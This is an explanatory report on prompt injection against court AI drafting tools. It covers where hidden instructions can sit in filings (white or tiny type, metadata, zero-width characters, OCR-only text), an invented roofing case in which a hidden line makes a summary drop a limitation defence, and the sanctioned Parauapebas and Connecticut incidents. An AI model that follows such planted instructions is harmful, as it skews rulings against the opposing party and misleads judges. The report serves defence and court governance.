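# Manipulation of court AI by litigants, and how courts can govern AI-assisted drafting of decisions

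## How do courts use AI to draft decisions?

Courts in several countries use artificial intelligence (AI) to summarise case files and draft rulings. Most of these systems use a language model, a program that has learned patterns from a very large body of text and writes by repeatedly predicting what comes next. The documents that a court feeds into the program come mostly from the parties. Because the parties want to win, some have begun to write filings meant to influence the AI as well as the judge. In 2026, courts in Brazil and the United States punished people who had hidden instructions to AI in their filings. This is a form of prompt injection, which means placing instructions in material that a language model will read so that it follows them instead of its user's.

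Language models make mistakes, so a judge can also receive a flawed draft when nobody has tried to manipulate the system. In both cases, the risk depends on how the draft is produced and who checks it. "Court AI" here means any AI system that a court or judge uses to read, sort, summarise or draft case documents. A "drafting assistant" is court AI that produces text meant for a ruling, from a case summary to a full draft.

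### From the file to the signature

In a motion for summary judgment, a party asks an American court to decide a case without a trial. These motions often come with volumes of witness transcripts and other evidence. *Judges using AI to draft rulings, prepare for hearings* (Wu, 2026) describes how Xavier Rodriguez, a federal trial judge in Texas, would start on one in an imagined age-discrimination suit. He would upload everything and ask an AI tool to identify statements that appear discriminatory.

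Before the model can process the upload, other software has to extract the text from the files. A PDF made on a computer usually stores machine-readable text, called a text layer. A scan of a paper document is only a picture, so the software must run optical character recognition (OCR) to convert the shapes of letters into characters. TRT14's *Relatório Executivo*, an inventory of AI projects in Brazil's labour courts as of July 2025, includes planned tools that pair a language model with OCR to check whether an appeal is admissible and to calculate the sums a worker is owed.

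Many drafting tools give the model only the extracted text, not an image of the page. The text layer can differ from the visible text, which is what a person sees when reading normally. A bad scan produces wrong words, and a file can contain text that nobody looking at the page would notice.

The software then joins the extracted text to the court's instructions. A prompt is the input a user gives the model, typically a request in ordinary language. A system prompt is a standing instruction that the tool's operator writes in advance and the software attaches to each request. Brazilian courts have published some of the instructions they use. *Assistente virtual para redação jurídica* (2025), from the federal appeals court TRF6, gives the assistant the persona of a teacher of Portuguese and legal writing, and asks for direct, concise language in orders and judgments. A prompt on the website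 of TJPE, the state court of Pernambuco, also covers the content of the case. It assigns the model the role of a judge with expertise in eight fields, from constitutional to consumer law, who drafts orders, decisions and judgments. It instructs the model to ask for the case data, for instance as a PDF, and then to summarise the claimant's facts and requests and every argument of the defence.

The model receives its instructions and the case file as one long text. Developers train models to give the operator's instructions more weight than the documents, but nothing in the input forces the model to treat a sentence in a party's brief as evidence rather than as an instruction. Prompt injection exploits this by placing instructions to the model in the documents.

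Many drafting assistants also use retrieval. The software searches a fixed collection, such as a database of precedents or the court's own templates, picks out passages that seem to fit the case and adds them to the input. The regional labour court of Rio Grande do Sul, in southern Brazil, teaches its staff to write text templates in Pangea, a program that serves as the database for the court's drafting assistant, Galileu (TRT4, 2025).

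Without retrieval, a model relies on patterns from its training and may produce fabricated authority, meaning a case, statute or quotation that does not exist. Jaitley, Linna and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts*, quote an American judge whose law clerk, out of curiosity, asked an AI tool to write a memo on a question she had just researched herself. Ten of the eleven cases it cited were fake. Retrieval makes fabrication less likely because it gives the model real documents to use, but it does less to prevent subtler mistakes, such as misstating what a real case decided.

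The AI may produce a timeline, a memo or a complete draft ruling, which a judge or clerk then edits. Christopher Patterson, chief judge of a Florida trial circuit, told Wu that he adds facts, case law and findings to the draft, which takes less time than starting from scratch. The draft becomes a ruling when the judge signs it, and the signed document need not show which sentences came from the model.

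### How close each task comes to the decision

Courts use AI for tasks that differ greatly in importance. A chronology puts dated events in order, and anyone with the file can check it line by line. Rodriguez told Wu that the tool instantly produces a chronology that used to take his clerks 30 to 45 minutes or more. A procedural history, which describes what each side filed and what the court has already ordered, is similar. According to Bloomberg Law's *Courts Explore More AI Use as Lawyers Take the Lead, Judges Say* (2026), federal judges are trying generative AI for procedural histories, jury instructions and questions to ask at hearings.

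Summaries affect the decision more than they seem to, because a summary of two hundred pages leaves out nearly everything, and a judge who works from it will not know what is missing. Legal research determines which rules the judge considers, though a reader can look up each source. Drafting the reasoning means connecting the facts to the law, and deciding the outcome means choosing who wins.

Judges who use AI say they decide the outcome themselves. Rodriguez sometimes has AI draft a ruling in an area of law he knows well, after he has decided the case. He also said in Law360's *How 3 Courts Are Approaching AI Adoption* that he uses no AI for adjudicative tasks. The two statements are compatible only if writing the reasons is separate from judging. That is open to doubt, because writing also tests the result. A judge who struggles to justify a conclusion on paper may change it, while a model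 will produce a fluent justification for almost any conclusion it is given.

TRT4's *Ata de reunião Subcomitê de Governança de Inteligência Artificial* (2026) records how the court's AI committee sorted its tools into the risk classes of Brazil's national rules on 14 May 2026. The committee classed Galileu, which summarises documents and produces supporting text for rulings, as low-risk, on condition that the judge supervises the work and finalises the document. It classed three general chat tools (Chat-JT, Google's Gemini and NotebookLM) as high-risk because users could ask them to weigh evidence or to conclude how the law applies to a set of facts. For Chat-JT, the committee cited the open conversation interface. The classification therefore depends much more on what a tool lets users ask for than on the underlying model. Classing summaries as low-risk also makes it easy to underestimate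 their influence on a busy judge.

### How common the use is

The best figures for the United States come from Jaitley and colleagues, a group based mainly at Northwestern University that includes Judge Rodriguez. In December 2025, they sent a short questionnaire to 502 judges, drawn at random from their list of 1,738 active federal judges in proportion to the numbers of bankruptcy, magistrate, district and appeals judges. Of the 502, 112 (22.3%) replied.

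Just over 60% of the judges who replied had used at least one of twelve named AI tools in their judicial work, but only 22.4% did so weekly or daily, and 38.4% had never used any. The most common task was legal research, at 30.0%, followed by reviewing documents, at 15.5%. Of the 110 judges who answered the question about tasks, only two (1.8%) reported using AI to draft documents filed in cases, such as orders and opinions, and three (2.7%) to edit them.

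The survey received 112 replies, which gives a margin of error of about nine percentage points either way, and only six appeals judges took part. Judges interested in AI may have been more likely to answer, or those who use it quietly may have been less likely to, and we cannot tell which from the survey. Fifteen judges gave inconsistent answers, saying in one place that they do not use AI in their work and in another that they use one of the listed tools, three of them weekly. Judges also may not know how much their clerks and staff use AI. They reported more use by clerks and staff than by themselves, with 39.8% saying that others in chambers use it for legal research, and Jaitley and colleagues think judges are more likely to under-report staff use than over-report it. The finding that almost no federal judge drafts filed documents with AI is therefore weaker evidence about what clerks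 do.

A set of interviews gives more detail about a much narrower group. The National Center for State Courts (NCSC), a non-profit that supports American state courts, ran them with the Thomson Reuters Institute, whose parent company sells AI tools to lawyers and courts. NCSC's *Judicial use of generative AI* describes hour-long interviews with 13 state and federal judges in ten states, held in October and November 2025. The interviewers chose early adopters, so the fact that all 13 used generative AI does not show how common the practice is.

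The interviews show that judges who are enthusiastic about AI still limit how they use it. According to Law360's *Judges Using AI For Some Tasks, But Cautious About Risks*, they mostly used it for low-risk work such as planning training events and drafting speeches. Some used it to summarise filings or suggest questions for oral argument, and some had tried drafting opinions with it, but only after deciding the case themselves. Several avoided AI for legal research because checking every result used up the time it had saved. In the Northwestern survey, by contrast, research was the most common use. The tools may explain part of the difference, since the survey's respondents favoured AI built into established legal databases. Westlaw's was the most widely used, at 38.4%.

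Neither study is representative of state courts, where most American judges sit. Practice varies widely among these courts. New Jersey's courts built an internal tool that staff use to upload and query documents. Officials there told Law360 that it grew from 11 pilot users in early 2025 to more than 2,000. In Cook County, Illinois, which includes Chicago, judges were not cleared to use AI at all, and Judge Nichole Patton said nobody knew whether any did so anyway.

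### Three drafting assistants

Brazil has gone further than the United States in building its own systems. TRT14's inventory of 24 labour courts lists 26 AI projects, 14 of them generative. Galileu was among the few generative tools already in production. It reads the filings in a case, generates reports and helps draft decisions. TRT4 launched it in March 2025 and by September was running a second pilot at appeal level. In TRT4's *Ata de reunião* (2025), an official reports high user satisfaction in the pilot's first week, but that is not evidence that the drafts were accurate. The course plan in TRT4's *Treinamento Galileu 2º Grau* (2026) offers 400 places to appeal-level judges, assistants and trainees. The plan makes human review mandatory and presents new functions that check drafts for issues including spelling errors and grounds for a motion for clarification.

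STJ Logos operates on a larger scale. Brazil's Superior Court of Justice (STJ), the highest court for questions of ordinary federal law, introduced it in February 2025. Staff can ask questions about a case file through a chat window, search the court's case law in everyday language and generate draft decisions. Each of the 33 judges' chambers can write its own prompts, store them in a shared library and copy those of other chambers. This lets good prompts spread quickly, and presumably faulty ones too. The STJ's *Relatório do Presidente* (2026) reports that 261,117 decisions were drafted with the help of the tool's main functions from its launch to June 2026. The court issued 781,783 decisions in 2025. If it kept that pace over the whole period, Logos helped draft a little under a quarter of its decisions.

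The American counterpart is smaller. The Los Angeles County Superior Court began testing a tool from the start-up Learned Hand in February 2026. KFI AM 640's *L.A. County Courts Test AI Tool to Help Judges Write Rulings* (2026), relaying the Los Angeles Times, reports that about six civil judges are participating. The tool condenses hundreds of pages of filings, can draw on samples of a judge's writing, and drafts tentative rulings. In California, a judge issues a tentative ruling before the hearing so the parties can object to mistakes before the ruling becomes final. The court plans to run the pilot for a year and has limited it to certain civil motions.

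Learned Hand combines models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The company says it tests for bias and accuracy, but as of May it had published no results, according to CalMatters' *California judges are testing a new AI clerk* (2026). The same reporters obtained documents that raise the possibility of using the product in criminal cases. Riverside County, also in southern California, has a $10,000 agreement to try it. CalMatters found that the users there are mainly court attorneys, who use it to draft research memos for the judges. Learned Hand told Wu that trial courts in ten states and the Michigan Supreme Court also use its AI.

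### Why courts adopt them

Courts most often cite caseload as their reason for using AI to draft decisions. Daily Journal's *Los Angeles County Superior Court to pilot AI tool* (2026) reported that the court presented its pilot as help with managing cases. Patterson pointed to rising filings, and the help matters most in courts where judges have no team of clerks. The labour court TRT4, in its plan for the launch session, *Lançamento ferramentas Galileu, E-menta e Aegis pela Administração/Linova* (2025), cited its backlog, a need for more uniform judgments and a need to formalize the use of AI in drafting. An official tool gives the court at least some control over what its staff use.

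The STJ's 33 judges received a record 508,666 cases in 2025, more than 15,000 each. By comparison, the STJ says India's Supreme Court, which has 34 judges, issues around a thousand decisions a year.

It is harder to tell whether drafting assistants relieve such pressure. The STJ compared January to June 2024, before Logos, with the same months of 2026, and found that chambers that used the tool for at least a quarter of their drafts issued about 25% more decisions. By then, however, the court had also called in 350 temporary judges to assist the chambers and sworn in 214 new staff, most of whom went to work in the chambers. Chambers that adopted Logos eagerly may also have differed from the rest to begin with. Only a comparison with chambers that rarely used it, over the same months, could separate the effect of the software from that of the extra people, and even then the number of decisions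 would not measure their quality. Herman Benjamin, the court's outgoing president, blames the volume of cases on the STJ's having become a general third level of appeal. He wants instead to limit the court to cases of national relevance, as a 2026 law now provides.

AI may also be adding to the work it is supposed to reduce. Judges in the NCSC interviews worried that people without lawyers would use it to file more and longer documents, and one described "dramatic" increases already. Patton's colleagues in Cook County report filings, apparently written with AI, that contain facts with no basis in the case. They don't have enough clerks to review these filings thoroughly.

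## How can a party's filing steer the court's AI?

A party's filing can steer a court's AI because the model can't reliably distinguish instructions from evidence. It receives both in the same sequence of text, and any part of that sequence can affect the output, including a sentence on page 40 of a brief.

### Why the model cannot separate commands from evidence

Databases had a similar weakness. In SQL injection, an attacker types a database command into a form field, such as the box for a name, and the database runs it. Programmers now prevent this by sending the command and the user's entry separately, so the database never treats the entry as a command. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C argues that language models have no equivalent fix. A model has no separate place for data, only a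 text to continue, so it may never be possible to rule out prompt injection completely.

David C calls the language model an "inherently confusable deputy". In computer security, a confused deputy is a program tricked into using its powers for someone who lacks them. A court's drafting assistant fits this description because it can write the neutral memo that a judge reads before a hearing, which a litigant cannot do, and the litigant supplies part of what it reads.

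To help the model tell instructions from documents, developers put markers around each part of the input to show whether it came from the operator, the user or an outside source. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) wrapped identical passages of web text in different markers and trained a simple classifier to recognise which marker had been used from the model's internal activity. Because the wording was the same each time, the classifier could learn only the effect of the marker.

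The researchers then gave the models text whose style conflicted with its marker. Text that sounded like a user's request mostly registered as one, even when the marker labelled it as outside material. Injections succeeded more often when this confusion was stronger. Ye and colleagues studied general-purpose models, not court tools, but drafting assistants run on such models too. A sentence in a motion that sounds like an instruction from the judge's office may therefore influence the assistant somewhat as a real instruction would.

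How much weight the AI gives to text in a filing depends on the product. Benjamin Smith, a litigation lawyer in London, asked providers of legal AI how they handle uploaded documents (*Mitigating The Risks Of Prompt Injection*, 2026). They told him that their platforms treat uploads as untrusted reference material, separate from the user's instructions, but conceded that no system can certify a document as completely free of prompt injection.

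A planted instruction can backfire. *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026) reports tests of models that grade other AI systems' answers. The grading accuracy of one model, Haiku, rose from 74.6% to 88.1% when the researchers planted a note to the evaluator, probably because the model counted the note as evidence against the answer containing it. A litigant who plants an instruction risks a similar result, because they don't know how the court's tool will react.

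### Where instructions can hide

A PDF's text layer can differ from the visible page. In *Are We Reading the Same Brief?*, Scott Schlegel, an appeals judge in Louisiana, used a thought experiment to ask whether a judge and the court's AI might therefore sometimes be reading different documents.

Official notices now warn judges about hidden text in filings. The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Guidance for Judicial Office Holders* (2025), which applies in England and Wales, defines "white text" as text that human readers cannot see but computers can detect, such as white type on a white background. The Conselho Nacional de Justiça (CNJ), which supervises the administration of Brazil's courts, gives a longer list of examples in *Nota Técnica N. 2635739* (2026). So does CIJMG, a centre that advises judges in the Brazilian state of Minas Gerais, in *O fenômeno do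 prompt oculto como nova modalidade de litigância de má-fé* (2026).

A party can hide text from human readers on the page itself by matching it to the background colour, setting it in tiny type, placing it underneath another object or putting it just outside the visible area. In the Connecticut case, the court found that tiny white type remained "ordinary, machine-readable text to any system that processes the file", as quoted in EDRM's *Court Sanction for Plaintiff’s Use of Prompt-Injection* (2026).

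Text can also be hidden off the visible page, in comments, hidden layers or metadata, which is information stored about a file, such as its title and author. Most readers never open the metadata. Zero-width characters take up no space on the screen, but software still processes them. Images can hide text too, because OCR can pick up words too faint or small for a person to notice.

The Minas Gerais centre also lists visible places that people tend to skip, such as captions, bibliographies and the last pages of a long document. An instruction there is not strictly hidden, since anyone reading the page would see it, but it can have the same effect as a hidden one if the judge relies on a summary.

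The CNJ also lists as a risk the retrieval store, the collection that a drafting assistant searches for precedents and templates. An instruction in a party's brief normally affects one case, but an instruction in the retrieval store could affect any case for which the software selects the document containing it. Searching the current case file would not reveal it. Parties cannot usually write to a court's template database, so the risk is greatest where the collection includes past filings or outside web pages.

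Smith notes that a client or third party could give a lawyer a document containing a hidden instruction, which the lawyer then passes on in good faith. He considers the risk small for most documents exchanged in litigation, because they were written before anyone expected a dispute. Witness statements and expert reports prepared for the case deserve more suspicion. He thinks the opposing party's lawyer, rather than the judge, is most likely to run such a document through AI.

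Hidden text of this kind would have had very little effect in a paper file. In CONPEDI's *Direito, Governança e Novas Tecnologias IV* (2026), Gilberto Batista Santos describes the electronic filing as a document addressed to both people and machines. Courts' rules on what a party may put in a filing developed when only people read filings.

### Leaked information and altered behaviour

The CNJ divides the risks of prompt injection into two groups. One is leakage, where the model's output reveals something it should not, such as passwords, sealed information, personal data or the court's internal instructions. The other is manipulation of behaviour, where the attacker tries to make the model, for example, distort a summary, leave out a relevant argument, favour one party's position or change a case's priority.

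Leakage is easier to catch because the court can define much of the forbidden content in advance. A filter outside the model can search each answer for a password, a case number under seal or a sentence from the system prompt, and block the answer before anyone receives it. A litigant gains little from a leak that stays inside the court, since parties normally do not see what a drafting assistant writes. A leak becomes dangerous when the text leaves the court, for example when a judge copies a protected name from a draft into a published ruling.

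The CNJ warns that a summary contaminated by a hidden instruction can still look formally impartial. A filter can find a word that should not be there, but it cannot easily detect that a paragraph is missing or that the weaker argument comes first. The judge has no uncontaminated summary to compare it with, and two such summaries of the same file would differ anyway.

### From the page to the draft: an invented case

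Suppose a homeowner, Alder, sues Brook, a roofing company, over a defective roof. Brook finished the roof in March 2019, and Alder sued in September 2024. The law in this invented jurisdiction gives Alder four years from completion to sue. In its written answer, Brook raises a limitation defence, arguing that the claim came too late. It also disputes the cost of repair and blames Alder for neglecting the gutters. If Brook is right about the time limit, it wins the whole case.

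Alder asks the court for judgment without a trial. On page 6 of the motion, the judge would see this:

> The roof leaked within weeks of completion. Brook's own inspector recorded eleven defects. Brook has never repaired them. Alder is entitled to the full cost of replacement.

The software extracts the following from the same page. The brackets stand in for the hidden line, which the example describes without giving its wording:

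> The roof leaked within weeks of completion. Brook's own inspector recorded eleven defects. [A line in white type tells AI systems to leave Brook's limitation defence out of any summary.] Brook has never repaired them. Alder is entitled to the full cost of replacement.

A clerk uploads the motion, Brook's answer and Brook's response to the motion, then asks the drafting assistant for a neutral summary of both sides' arguments. If the model follows the hidden line, the clerk might receive this:

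> Alder seeks the full cost of replacing the roof and relies on an inspection report that lists eleven defects. Brook denies that the roof needs replacing and puts the cost of repair at a third of the sum claimed. Brook also argues that Alder made the damage worse by neglecting the gutters.

Every sentence in the summary is true, and Brook even gets more space than Alder. A judge who compares the summary with Alder's motion will find no mistake, because Alder had no reason to dwell on Brook's best argument there. Checking each sentence against its source will not help either, since that tests only what the summary includes.

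The clerk then asks for a draft ruling based on the summary. The hidden line is no longer needed, because the court's own summary now carries the omission. The draft might find that Brook broke the contract, discuss the cost of repair and reduce the award for the neglected gutters, which would make it look balanced. It would still order Brook to pay on a claim that may have expired about eighteen months before Alder sued.

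To notice the gap, the judge would have to open Brook's answer and check whether each defence it lists appears in the summary. The judge could also notice it from the dates, but only if the judge sees them and thinks of the time limit. At a hearing, Brook's lawyer would very likely mention the missing defence. If the court decides on the papers alone, Brook will discover the omission when it reads the ruling.

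Even then, the omission would not prove that Alder had manipulated anything. A model can drop an important argument without being instructed to. Someone would have to examine the text in the file to find out which happened.

### Influence that hides nothing

A party can also influence court AI with text that everyone can see. Lawyers already write to suit their readers, and could easily write to suit a model too. A party might use headings that match the questions a judge is likely to ask the tool, or put its strongest point in a short paragraph that is easy to reuse in a summary. Most of these techniques also help human readers.

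Models may respond to such wording more than they should. *Same Facts, Different Decision* (Wang, Chi and Jiang, 2026) tested models that return only a probability, a choice or a score. It started with questions the models answered correctly, then added comments to the material and labelled them as coming from outside. A comment could reinterpret a known fact, add a step of reasoning, suggest a different reading of the test or argue that a wrong answer had better support. It could not add a fact or tell the model what to answer, and a separate model removed comments that broke these rules. The comments still overturned about a third of the correct decisions made by Jev, the main model tested.

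The models were answering benchmark questions, such as rating the tone of a film review, not writing rulings. But lawyers routinely make similar comments. Wang and colleagues count any change of decision as manipulation unless an authorised source has changed the facts. That definition makes sense for an anonymous comment on a customer-service ticket, but it cannot work in court, where the parties have a right to argue about what undisputed facts mean and judges are supposed to change their minds when the argument is good.

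A party can also influence a model by repeating an argument or filing more text. When a file is too long for the model to process at once, the software may split it up or retrieve only the passages that seem relevant. An argument that appears thirty times then has more chances of being selected than a reply that appears once. A party that files 400 pages against an opponent's 20 may also take up more of the summary, because a tool that condenses everything at the same rate gives it twenty times the space. The size of these effects depends on the tool's design, and a good tool would correct for them.

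Confident false statements can also mislead the court's AI. If a brief says "it is undisputed" that the defendant received a letter, the AI's summary may repeat the claim without its source. A model can easily drop a qualification such as "according to the claimant" when it condenses text, and the claim then reads like a fact the court has established.

Fabricated authorities can reach a draft by the same route. A model asked to summarise a brief will usually describe the cases as the brief does, and it will not detect an invented one unless the software looks it up. CIJMG treats citing invented cases as negligence, because the person relied on AI output without checking it, and treats prompt injection, or planting hidden instructions, as deliberate fraud. That distinction fits most incidents so far, but a litigant could also invent a case on purpose, with the same effect on the draft.

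A proposed order is the filing closest to the ruling itself. In some courts, a party drafts one for the judge to sign, often at the judge's request. It may state disputed facts as findings and leave out the other side's arguments, and it already has the format a drafting assistant must produce. If a clerk uploads it and asks for a draft, the model can follow its structure and wording. In *The Ethics and Philosophy of AI in Legal Practice*, an episode of their podcast on California appeals, Kowal and Lewis discuss trial judges who unknowingly sign orders containing fabricated cases. This can happen when a proposed order includes an invented citation, even if the court uses no AI.

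### Where advocacy ends and manipulation begins

All of these methods aim to influence the outcome, but so does every filing, so a rule against influencing the court's AI would forbid advocacy. Two narrower tests are more promising: whether the opponent can see the communication, and whether it gives the judge a reason or only exploits a weakness in the software.

The visibility test builds on a long-standing rule of procedure. Courts generally forbid ex parte communications, which are contacts with the judge that exclude the other side, because nobody can answer an argument they have not heard. The Connecticut court compared hidden instructions to this kind of improper contact. *Hidden in Plain Sight*, a commentary by the law firm Holland & Hart, explains that opposing counsel cannot see the instructions, evaluate them or respond. One advantage of the test is that a court can apply it without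 knowing which model read the filing, or whether any model did.

However, the test misses an instruction to AI in ordinary black type. The opponent can see that instruction and object to it, but a model may already have followed it. The test also catches innocent material if a court applies it to all invisible text. Schlegel mentions OCR errors and leftover boilerplate as explanations for words that do not appear on the page. Invisible text is a reason to look more closely at the content, which shows whether anyone was trying to instruct a machine.

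The reason test works better on the visible instruction, because a command to an AI system to favour one party gives a judge no reason to do so. The Connecticut court distinguished commands from argument when it wrote that the concealed text "is not argument addressed to the Court or to the opposing party", according to 404 Media's *Person Hides Prompt Injection in Legal Filing*. One way to apply the test is to imagine the lawyer reading the passage aloud at the hearing, where an argument would keep its force but an instruction to software would sound absurd.

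But advocacy has always exploited its readers' weaknesses too. Advocate's *AI edits create a perfect final draft*, an article in a lawyers' magazine, quotes advice from the former California judge Marcus Kaufman: "Don’t write in a way that makes readers think, because they might not." Lawyers choose vivid words and repeat their best points because judges are busy and get tired. *Does Lawyering Matter?*, a study of briefs in 444 American employment cases, tries to predict who wins from features such as sentence length and words like "clearly". If taking advantage of a reader's limited attention were manipulation, much ordinary legal writing would be manipulation.

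The two tests give the following results for the methods described above:

| What the party does | Can the opponent see it? | Does it give the judge a reason? |
|---|---|---|
| Hides an instruction to AI | No | No |
| Puts an instruction to AI in visible text | Yes | No |
| Words real arguments to suit a model | Yes, but not its effect on the tool | Yes |
| Repeats points or files in bulk | Yes | Adds no new reason |
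| Cites a fabricated authority | Yes | Only a false one |
| Submits a one-sided proposed order | Yes, if the opponent receives a copy | Yes, where it argues from the record |

Courts should use the reason test to decide whether an instruction to AI is manipulation, and consider the instruction's visibility when judging how serious it is. A party that commands the court's software is trying to bypass the judge, whether or not the command is visible. Hiding the command is more serious because it prevents anyone from answering it, and it is also strong evidence of intent. A fabricated authority is wrong simply because it is false, and courts punished false citations long before they used AI. Bulk filing should usually be handled through page limits.

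The hardest case is a party that tests its brief on the same model the court uses and keeps rewriting until the summary favours it. Wang and colleagues refined their comments similarly, by repeatedly querying the model and building on whatever changed its answer. The finished brief could pass both tests, since the opponent can read every word and each sentence offers a reason. Lawyers also rehearse before mock juries and adjust their arguments to the reactions, and nobody calls that fraud. As long as the text is honest and makes sense to a human reader, this should count as advocacy. If such a brief sways the court's tool too easily, the court has to fix the tool or stop relying on it.

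## Which attempts have courts discovered so far?

The two best-documented attempts come from a labour claim in northern Brazil and a civil suit in Connecticut. In each case, somebody hid an instruction in white type, but it did not change the ruling. Courts punished both attempts in 2026, within about a year of an American judge's public warning that such manipulation could happen.

### The warnings

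Schlegel, the Louisiana appeals judge, published his thought experiment in November 2025, according to Lee and Wood's *The Court Prompt Injection Was the Harmless One* (2026). He had read that hidden words in academic papers seemed to be manipulating automated reviews, and he wondered whether litigants would try the same thing on courts. Job applicants had already tried it on employers. Ward's *In the age of AI, litigators must read between the lines* (2026) cites a 2023 report of applicants who put white text in their résumés to get past screening software.

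Schlegel imagined that a summary might favour one side's argument and ignore the other's, that an automated check might approve a defective filing, or that software that sorts cases by urgency might move one to the front of the queue. He wrote that he was no security expert and hoped he was wrong. He added that suppliers might already be stripping hidden text from files before the model reads them.

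Brazilian courts issued their own warnings about hidden prompts before they had a ruling on them to cite. The state court of Rondônia published a technical note on the subject in 2025, according to *Quando a petição vira armadilha* by Daniel Sagin, who chairs the AI committee of the Mato Grosso state bar association. CIJMG, in Minas Gerais, issued its warning on 5 May 2026, a week before the Parauapebas ruling. CIJMG wrote that decisions on hidden prompts were "still scarce", and the rulings it described all concerned fabricated authorities or other false citations. Its examples of hidden instructions were generic, such as one telling an AI agent to grant free legal aid and an urgent order.

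### Parauapebas, Brazil

On 12 May 2026, the 3rd Labour Court of Parauapebas, in the state of Pará, decided *Elisandro Martins de Barros v. Renato Ribeiro de Lima* (case 0001062-55.2025.5.08.0130). The claimant asked the court to recognise that he had been an employee and to award him severance pay, overtime and hazard pay. His lawyers valued the claim at R$842,500.87. The defendant never filed an answer or came to the hearing, according to Lerer's *When Text Became a Weapon*. The judge, named in Marques's *Prompt injection* as Luiz Carlos de Araujo Santos Junior, granted part of the claim.

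The petition that opened the case contained a line addressed to AI, in white type on a white background. The line, which Sagin reproduces from the judgment, instructed the AI to contest the petition superficially and not to challenge the documents, whatever other command it received.

Read literally, the instruction was aimed at the defendant's lawyer rather than the judge's software, because judges do not contest petitions. In Brazil, the *contestação* is the defendant's written answer, and courts generally presume that facts the defendant does not dispute are true. A lawyer who gave the petition to an AI tool and asked for a draft answer might have received a weak one that left the claimant's documents unchallenged.

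Many accounts in English describe it differently. Lee and Wood write that the line told the tribunal's AI to treat the filing lightly. Bush and Gray (2026), in *AI Prompt-Injection Hacking Creates Emerging Legal Risks*, also say it targeted the court's system. Sagin more carefully names three possible readers: the defendant, the defendant's lawyer and the court. The line could have affected the court too, since a drafting assistant reads the same petition. If a clerk had asked the assistant to list weaknesses in the claimant's evidence and it had followed the line, it might have reported few or none. But that would have been a side effect of an instruction written for a different task, so Parauapebas is weaker evidence of an attack on court AI than most reports suggest.

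The judge imposed the sanction regardless of whose AI the line would reach. Sagin quotes him as saying that the attempt to manipulate the justice system was complete once the lawyers filed the document, whether or not it achieved anything. In this case, the attempt could not have produced a weak answer because the defendant never filed one.

Accounts also differ on who found the line. Lee and Wood say that Galileu, TRT4's drafting assistant, flagged the passage and blocked it before the model processed it. Lerer explains that the national council for the labour courts had extended Galileu to other regions, including Pará. Marques also says that Galileu discovered the command. The law firm Alston & Bird, summarising the Connecticut judge's discussion of the case, says that an AI tool used by the Brazilian court caught it.

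Sagin credits the people at the court, who he says noticed formal anomalies while analysing the petition and exposed the text by changing the font colour. He mentions Galileu only as a system that the judgment names. The two versions are compatible if the software raised an alert and the judge then examined the file. Galileu therefore probably flagged the line, but it is much less certain that it kept the line away from the model. Sagin writes that, judging by public documentation, Brazilian courts generally rely on human review and stored records rather than filtering incoming files. Whether the line was blocked or only flagged matters to any court that wants to copy the result, because a filter removes hidden text before the model reads it, while a model that reports a suspicious command has already read it and might have followed it.

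The judge fined the two lawyers who had signed the petition about R$84,250 (US$16,000), which was 10% of the value of the claim. They were jointly liable for the fine, payable to the federal government. He did not fine the worker, because drafting a petition is the lawyer's job and a client has no technical knowledge of it. He also reported the lawyers to the Pará branch of the bar association and to the office that oversees conduct in the regional labour court. The lawyers could appeal this first-instance ruling.

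### Elliott v. New York Bariatric Group, Connecticut

Matthew Elliott, who has no lawyer, sued the New York Bariatric Group in October 2025, alleging privacy violations and discrimination. He asked the Connecticut Superior Court for a default, a ruling against a party that has failed to respond as the rules require. The chief clerk denied the request, and on 24 July 2026 Elliott tried again with a "Final and Conclusive Motion for Default".

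The motion contained hidden text under its heading and again at the end. Techdirt's *Pro Se Plaintiff Caught Hiding Prompt Injections In Court Filings* reproduces passages from the decision, in which Judge Walter Spader found that the text directed any AI model reviewing the document to agree with the filing and to work towards reversing the clerk's denial. A second filing that day contained part of the same text. Elliott addressed the text to any model that might read it, but he was asking for a specific ruling that only the court could give. His motion is therefore a clearer attempt to manipulate court AI than the Brazilian petition.

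On 31 July, Spader ordered Elliott to explain why he should not be punished and set a hearing for 4 August, according to eDiscovery Today's *A Pro Se Party Tried Prompt Injection. The Court Was Not Amused* (2026). The court had by then specifically warned Elliott about concealing text, but he hid more in his next filing, this time only jokes and nonsense. On the morning of the hearing he filed two more documents, one with a hidden greeting ("hi :) i hope yo ucant see me") and one with a hidden link to a video.

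Spader did not click on the link. Elliott told him that it led to a Nosferatu video, and the decision describes it that way. 404 Media, whose reporters downloaded the filings, identifies the video as the Nosferatu scene from *SpongeBob SquarePants*. When the writer at eDiscovery Today had ChatGPT summarise the decision, it called the link a SpongeBob SquarePants video, and he treated this as an AI mistake. ChatGPT had apparently added a true detail that was not in the decision. Such a detail would still be a fault in a judge's draft, which must be supported by the case file as well as accurate.

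At the hearing, Elliott called himself a dutiful citizen auditing the court's AI systems. Some of the court's orders had consisted of the single word "DENIED", and he wanted to know whether anybody was reading his filings. He said he had pasted part of the text into the second filing by mistake and had hidden the later messages as a joke. Spader did not believe the explanation.

Elliott later defended the audit in an email to 404 Media, saying it had only two possible outcomes. If the court had no AI system, nobody would ever discover the instruction. If it had one, the system's response would confirm this, which was all the audit was meant to do. He was wrong that nobody would discover the instruction without an AI system, because a person found it. He also ignored that the instruction told the software to agree with him. He could have tested whether software was reading his filings without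 asking for that, and if the instruction had worked as written, the defendant might have lost the motion because of it.

Reports disagree about who noticed the text. 404 Media credits someone working for the court. Bush and Gray write that Spader himself noticed unusual white space while reviewing the filings on paper, and Lee and Wood also say that he caught it on a printout. In the decision, as EDRM quotes it, "the Court" identified the text while reviewing the plaintiff's recent filings. American judges usually mean themselves when they write "the Court", though the phrase can include staff, so the judge is the most likely person to have noticed it. More importantly, the reports agree that a person spotted the gaps without the help of security software.

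The accounts also differ on the size of the type, which 404 Media puts at 3 points and Lee and Wood at 4. Spader called it "tiny-point type" and did not rely on the exact size. Ordinary text in a legal filing is about 12 points, so at either size the letters would be very hard to read even in black.

The court does not use AI to review filings, so the instruction had no effect on any ruling. Spader did use AI for his own decision. He used Google's Gemini to get a working translation of the Parauapebas judgment, which he cited as an illustration, and AI features in the legal database Westlaw to check his authorities. So a judge in a court like this may regularly use a language model without ever giving it a party's motion. Lee and Wood point out that Connecticut's protection will last only until its courts start using AI on filings.

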